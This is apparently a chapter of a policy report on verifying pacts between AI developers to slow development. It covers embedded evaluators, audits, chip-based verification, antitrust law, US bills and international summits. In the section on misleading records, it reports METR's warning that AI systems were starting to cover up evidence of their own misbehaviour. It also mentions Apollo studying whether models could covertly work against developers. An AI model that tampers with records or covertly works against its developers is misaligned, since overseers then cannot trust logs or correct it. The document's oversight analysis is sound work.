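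Finally, a pact that is stable at first may not stay stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed five-year pause between two leading AI powers and points out that computing power keeps growing even if both comply. As it grows, a country that is behind could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier in less time. Suppose catching up would take 12 months at first, and the other side needs eight months to detect the project and respond. Once the available computing power has doubled, catching up might take only six months, and the response would come two months too late. The partners would have to detect breaches faster, or agree from the start to limit the growth of computing power as well.

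## Checking that partners keep to it

A pact that releases all partners after a confirmed breach is useful only if they can confirm one. How hard that is depends mostly on which step they agreed to hold back.

If Alder breaks a promise not to release its model, Birch will hear about it from customers within hours. A secret training run is harder to spot. Outsiders can often tell that a large data centre is busy, but its chips could be training a new model or running an old one for customers. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's autumn review of Anthropic identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A rival could not have checked whether Anthropic kept to a 14-day waiting period for any of them, because it would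 not have known when the period began.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a release | Nearly everything | Public information |
| Postpone a training run | Building work, chip purchases and power use | The original date, and records of the jobs that ran on the chips |
| Cap computing power for research | A rough total for the whole company | Accounts that separate research from serving customers |
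| Keep a model out of internal use | Hardly anything | Records of who used the model and when |
| Wait before using a model in AI research | Hardly anything | The date training ended, records of what staff used the model for, and a definition of safety work |

### How likely detection has to be

Checks can deter a breach even if they might miss it. Suppose Birch would gain 6 points by breaking the pact unnoticed, but lose 20 if the others caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, Birch's average gain from breaking the pact is 6(1 − p) − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 6/26, or about 23%.

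This assumes that Birch keeps the gain only if the breach goes unnoticed. That is doubtful if Birch secretly uses a new model to build a better one, since it will still know how to build the better one after the others find out. If it keeps the 6 points either way, the chance of being caught has to exceed 6/20, or 30%, to deter it. If it keeps 25 points, no amount of checking will deter it, because even certain punishment would take away less than it gained.

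The penalty matters as much as the inspection. If Birch loses the gain when caught and the only further penalty is embarrassment worth 2 points, checks have to catch it more than three times out of four to deter it.

A small team of inspectors can reach a 23% chance of detection if it has complete records. If one in every 100 jobs on Birch's computers breaks the pact, inspectors who pick 27 jobs at random have a 24% chance of finding at least one violation. If they recognise only half of the violations they look at, they need to pick 53 jobs to reach 23%. The hard part is making sure that the list of jobs is complete.

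### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could see such records because they work inside the developer. In Amodei's plan, they would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

Bank examiners are a closer precedent for METR's access than for its authority. They work for the government and can demand records by law, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even legal authority is not always enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

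Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

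So far only METR has this much access. A middle tier of evaluators will see less but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

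OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which rewards shape what a model does:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
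| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that this is nothing like the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and its own description of the access is modest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement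 with four firms* quotes it as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

thezvi also thinks that developers in general, Anthropic included, are not delivering the full promise of employee-like access. This seems clearly right about OpenAI and only partly right about Anthropic. METR could check a waiting period there without seeing any model's architecture, because it would mainly need dates and usage records. At OpenAI, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI promised its rivals a waiting period tomorrow, it would be nobody's job to check it.

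### Auditors and board committees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, also covers companies that rejected Amodei's plan, such as Meta and Nvidia. Each signatory is to set up controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the White House, according to CNA (2026):

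| Date | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are in place, and the board committee has met to review compliance (the companies "will aim" for this meeting) |

Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the new year, but not as easily whether the audit is any good. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who confirm that a developer's own work is sound and assessors who apply independent methods. An auditor could probably satisfy the accord just by confirming that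 the developer's work is sound.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This does not cover the pace of development, so Meta could pass an audit while still refusing to coordinate on pace. To use these auditors for their own pact, Alder and Birch would have to add the pact's terms to the audit and have the results sent to each other as well as to their boards.

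### Risk reports and redacted evidence

Partners can also use the risk reports that developers publish, preferably after an outsider has compared them with the internal evidence. METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updates*. It read both the public and private versions of one section. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

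Estimates of speed also depend on which models they include. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If a pact had allowed each developer to go at most 1.5 times as fast as before, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, even after 11 weeks of unusually good access. Partners should therefore promise things that an inspector can count or date, such as computing power or days of waiting, instead of a rate of progress.

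Outside reviewers can still challenge a company's reading of its own rules. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has promised a report on where it stands.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of speeding up the race is a good reason to withhold the details, even for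 people who distrust the commercial reason.

Anthropic's answer to the problem of secrecy is to give a few evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. A partner then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is easier if the partner helped choose the evaluator. But secrets are also at risk once outsiders hold them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information leaked.

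In a pilot of one technical solution, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw, without seeing the model's weights. The hardware certified which code was running (attestation), and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot left some things unverified and that AVERI still had to trust Google in part. The method tests a particular model, so it can't rule out that the company has a stronger one elsewhere.

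### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic itself says that evaluators should be economically and operationally independent of the company they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, and they can stop inviting it to do evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, but METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them. A reader's comment on the report cites a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could leave the process silently at any time. Avoiding comparisons may keep companies in a voluntary scheme, but a partner deciding whether to keep waiting needs to know how the others compare.

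Financial auditing shows the danger of auditors depending on the companies they check. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that were false. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a similar concern. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

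Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. A critical report would then no longer put all their access at risk. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes could go further by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund. Until something like that exists, Alder and Birch could choose each other's evaluators from a list that both accept.

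Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He is right if the job is to find dangers nobody has thought of, but checking a specific promise takes far fewer people, provided they can choose at random what to look at.

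### Misleading records

A developer can mislead inspectors by giving them too much material as well as too little. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

Rules about what counts as evidence can also help a developer hide things. Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true finding out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is at least allowed to say that OpenAI declined.

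Even an honest company's records may be false if its AI systems have tampered with them. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems. Inspectors should therefore choose which records to check, without warning, from logs that neither staff nor models can alter.

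Private interviews help because an engineer may know of a computing job that the logs omit. But engineers will say little if they fear being fired. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi thinks this may discourage others from speaking to assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified. The partners could agree not to punish employees who report breaches to the evaluators.

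### Checks between states

Rival states are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their AI companies, so most verification proposals begin with chips, which can be counted because they come from a small number of factories.

Suppose two states agree not to start any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, the size at which California's AI safety law begins to apply. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would need about 96 days to reach that limit. They would draw around 40 megawatts, which the other state has a fair chance of noticing. A hidden cluster of 3,000 chips would draw only about 4 megawatts, but would need 2.6 years.

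Better algorithms make cheating easier. If the computing power needed for the same result halves every eight months, after 16 months the hidden chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months. The states would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller stockpiles.

| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power data and customs records | Large data centres and chip shipments | Exists |
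| Inspections of data centres and chip factories | How many chips there are, and whether anyone has moved them | Routine for nuclear material; a proposal for AI treaties |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia built optional software in 2025; compulsory checks under a treaty are a proposal |
| Chips that record training | Whether a chip took part in a forbidden run | Proposal |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Proposal |
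| Whistle-blowers | Hidden sites and false records | Exists, but no treaty programme for AI does |

A location check times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip to another continent, but not what the chip is computing.

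*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether developers are keeping to an agreement. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were training. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints on a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. The inspectors could repeat parts of that run to check the developer's account. They would also need to track chip sales, since a developer could otherwise train on chips it had never declared.

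Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistle-blowers. If each layer had a 5% chance of catching a breach, together they would have a 26% chance, just above the 23% in the example. The combined chance would be lower if one trick could defeat several layers. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. A whistle-blower programme needs no new hardware, so it could start much sooner, though an engineer in an authoritarian state who used it would risk far more than their job.

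## Competition law and legislation

A pact between Alder and Birch could be illegal even if it had good inspectors and sensible exit terms, because they are competitors and would be agreeing to keep products off the market. A court may see that as much like two oil companies agreeing to pump less oil.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (antitrust) statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output,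 because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

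Under competition law, a shared safety standard is less risky than an agreed limit. Suppose Alder and Birch publish a test for monitors, and each decides for itself whether to use it. Customers learn something about quality, and both companies remain free to release what they like. If the companies instead promise each other not to release a model until its monitor passes the test, they have agreed to limit output.

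A company that pauses alone faces fairly little legal risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. In the coordinated pausing scheme described earlier, the risk is therefore low if each developer stops voluntarily and much higher if they sign a pact. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend than a pact, because each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor. Even with a shared auditor, however, one developer's failed test would reduce another's output.

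The features that make a pause hold also help to prove that the developers agreed to it. For example, a document that binds nobody until all four have signed it would solve their trust problem, but it would give a plaintiff very strong evidence.

European law has a similar prohibition, with an exception for agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction and reach consumers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat technical standards favorably if anyone can help set them, the procedure is open, and no company has to comply. That would protect a common monitor test, but partners who need a binding promise would need another legal basis for it.

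### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They seek triple damages and an injunction.

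The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some conversations between companies would need a government waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

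According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware), the plaintiffs agree that AI needs to slow down for safety, but they object to the companies arranging the slowdown among themselves, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their objection is close to Zuckerberg's reason for refusing to coordinate.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that the companies agreed to do something, rather than just agreed with an essay. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint has needed facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The public replies to Amodei endorsed a slower pace but committed no one to a particular speed or date. OpenAI's admission that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks may help the plaintiffs more, although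 companies can work together on safety without agreeing on pace.

No ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Anthropic's training delay in November might give the plaintiffs something new to cite, but Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision.

### Whether the companies need permission

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted by CBS News). Altman thought OpenAI could begin without a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption, and compared AI to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

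Airlines share information about faults and near misses without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Altman is probably right that OpenAI and its rivals can start now if they are only comparing tests and warning each other about attacks. But Amodei is right that they need the government's help to agree on when each will train its next model.

A waiver might not be enough, because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Such a promise would not have prevented *Buist*. Informal mediation has the same weakness. In 1940, oil companies argued before the Supreme Court that government officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

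Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty already discourages cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. Antitrust law may explain that limit, but both companies also had trade secrets to protect.

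### Ways to make an agreement lawful

Official guidance is the quickest option. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into possible new ones. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned outright. The Mercatus Center suggests legal safe harbours for joint standards and safety testing. Guidance would show companies what the agencies intend to do, but courts would not have to follow it.

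Developers could also act through a professional body, like those that set ethical rules for doctors and lawyers. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that a professional ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly qualify for the rule of reason. The ban would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety, without directly affecting prices or output. A rule that keeps a finished model off the market might fail that last condition. The article says there is a respectable argument for this route, but does not predict that the ban would survive in court.

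A body with legal powers would be in a stronger position under competition law. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body, modelled on the brokers' regulator that Hassabis also uses as his example.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks (2026), would directly exempt some agreements to delay AI development from competition law. Companies could agree to delay or limit training, internal use or release if their exclusive purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include foreign theft of models, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the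 risk and the restriction.

The companies would not need the department's approval. But if they were sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

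Alder and Birch could therefore sign their pact the day after giving notice, but they might not learn for years whether the exemption had protected them. They should probably keep launch dates and prices out of the document and write down the safety reason for each delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so anyone who wanted a pact made public would have to persuade the companies to publish it.

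The exemption has changed since its first version. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from June 2026, proposed to protect companies that exchanged information to coordinate delays. The July bill explicitly protects agreements to delay as well. In September, Kitson reported that a defence bill was said to include the Schiff and Banks proposal, but described only an exemption for sharing information. Partners who want to rely on the exemption would need to check whether the wording on delay remains.

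Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross stated thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they would need neither an exemption nor an agreement with one another.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest promise American developers have made together. It covers internal controls and outside audits and leaves each company free to set its own pace, so it is unlikely to count as a limit on output.

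That also means the accord could not settle a dispute like Alder and Birch's, because a company could set up every control in it and still use a model before the model's monitor worked. The accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It gives nobody the power to block a model and states no penalty for abandoning the accord. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception case under existing law, but it could avoid this by openly withdrawing.

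Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough. In his second essay he wrote that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if the others were completely safe (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His argument is strong when applied to dangers that one careless developer can cause alone, but weaker for dangers that grow with the speed of the whole industry, since a promise kept by five of six companies would still slow most of the work.

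### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for a federal law has five parts. The last column considers how much of each a developer could achieve without the law:

| Principle | What the law would do | What one developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment before training or internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Nearly all of it |
| Testing and auditing | Require outside tests, and let the government block training, internal use or release | Invite testers, though they could not block anything |
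| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier developer admit them | Admit its own |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Impose a waiting period | Wait, and lose ground to rivals |
| Pacing | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Slow only its own models |

Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of its internal training and use, according to Fraza. But the power to block and the limit on the industry's pace, which most directly affect the order of steps, would achieve little without a law.

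In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and tests. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed the important ones. By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify regulating AI like aircraft, with mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use.

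Anthropic's June framework includes some details that the November outline lacks. According to The Decoder, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

A government that can block a model can also abuse that power. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and in June he asked for protection against political favouritism. His company, Anthropic, has reason to care about this because the Trump administration placed export controls on two of its models in 2026 and lifted them around the beginning of July. A waiting period that applies to every developer gives officials less room to favour anyone, but they could still use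 their discretion when deciding which models count as significantly more capable.

### Should federal law override stronger state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These publication requirements do not restrict when a developer can train its next model.

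The White House wants to stop states from going further. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order could not block states. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to act on a plan that would let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection but forbid them to regulate AI development (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

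Supporters of a federal override of state laws can argue that 50 sets of rules would be costly to follow. A developer that sells one model nationwide might, in practice, have to obey the strictest state. Supporters of state laws can reply that a national rule could quickly become outdated. If Congress set a 60-day waiting period and barred states from requiring more, a state could not lengthen it when new evidence suggested that 60 days was too short.

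In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would place a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months. States could still regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

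The draft sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke one requirement for 60 days would owe at most $60 million, which is less than half a day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. If Congress used the same fines to enforce a waiting period, a large developer in a close race might pay them rather than wait.

At first, Anthropic would accept a federal override of state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. According to Fraza, Amodei went further in November, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, so that passing a test would not excuse them for ignoring a danger the test had missed.

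### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks's objection about compliance costs is easiest to judge with a hypothetical example. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million.

The Obernolte and Trahan draft is one way to confine the rules to the frontier, as Amodei wants. It covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so the same $10 million would be less than 2% of revenue for any of them. The makers of small, specialised models whom Sacks wants to protect would be exempt. If Congress keeps the threshold high, this largely answers the objection about cost.

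Aidan Gomez of Cohere is more concerned about who makes the rules. The investor Bill Gurley shares this concern, and Huang and Isaac quote him as insisting that the developers "can't write the rules". High revenue thresholds do not resolve it, because leading companies could still shape the tests to suit their own methods. A regulator that writes the tests and assigns the evaluators would help, provided it has enough experts from outside those companies.

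Even fair rules would also give leading developers an advantage, because they passed many capability levels before the rules existed, while a newcomer would have to satisfy regulators at each one. Amodei could say that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever builds it, which is true, but partners should still expect the newcomer to resent the difference. Pacing rules can also work against the leaders, because a company that must wait before using its best model gives its rivals time to catch up. A long waiting period would therefore be an odd rule for Anthropic to request if its only aim were to protect its lead.

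### Congress in December 2026

These are the main proposals that bear on the order of steps:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In its new version, override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement | Trahan was rewriting it in November; Obernolte had not accepted the changes |
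| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Exempt safety cooperation, including agreed delays, from antitrust law | Introduced in July; reportedly part of a defence bill in September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Secure AI Development Act | Set up tests before deployment and voluntary incident reports | Introduced in July |
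| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut down the most powerful systems | Introduced in July |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft. As described there, none of the five would impose a waiting period or a cap on computing power. The Senate draft comes closest to Amodei's second principle, but it would also override state laws, a step he opposes.

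Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

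Trump could veto any bill the Democrats pass, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects a veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override it. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction on AI hurt them.

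## Disputes between allied governments

Congress's decisions will also affect American allies. Most of them have no frontier developer, and their companies and ministries use American models. Since 2023, allied governments and the United States have repeatedly agreed that AI should be safe and beneficial, but they have disagreed about what should come first.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not agree to delay anything, and binding regulation was not one of the summit's goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

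Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at the time, wanted tests first and laws later. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he complained that only the developers had been testing new models. On the summit's second day, which China did not attend, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. When a reporter asked whether a voluntary agreement was enough, Sunak replied that laws take time and that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for", according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. He expected that binding requirements would eventually be necessary.

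Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, thought Sunak's focus on extreme risks was too narrow and wanted governments to act immediately on the full range of AI's harms. The summit did not have to resolve this disagreement about which dangers were most pressing, because each country could set up its own safety institute and choose what to study.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies came much closer to agreeing on an order of steps. They promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own thresholds, and its only obligation to governments was to publish a policy by the next summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union (EU) also agreed to work on common thresholds, which could have given governments a say in when a company had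 to stop.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. The French hosts put more emphasis on jobs, energy use and open access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. If their public statements were sincere, they had nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security.

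There is some reason to doubt the British explanation, because The Guardian reported later that month that ministers had delayed a promised bill on the most powerful models, partly to align with the Trump administration. But Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) that month, which fits its stated concern. The United States refused because of the burden of rules, while Britain may have refused because of the declaration's content, to stay close to an ally, or both.

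At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments avoided the dispute by asking less of one another. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his country totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could still support the declaration because it created no such governance. It also didn't require anyone to delay developing AI capabilities, so the countries that had split in Paris could all sign.

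### The European Union postpones its own rules

The EU had chosen the opposite order to Sunak's. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, before European standards bodies had written the technical standards companies would use to comply. Many of the act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit decisions or policing, and AI built into products like medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data and make sure people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

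The standards fell behind schedule. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which had proposed the act, replied that there would be no pause. In November France and Germany backed a 12-month delay, and the Commission proposed its own postponement the same week.

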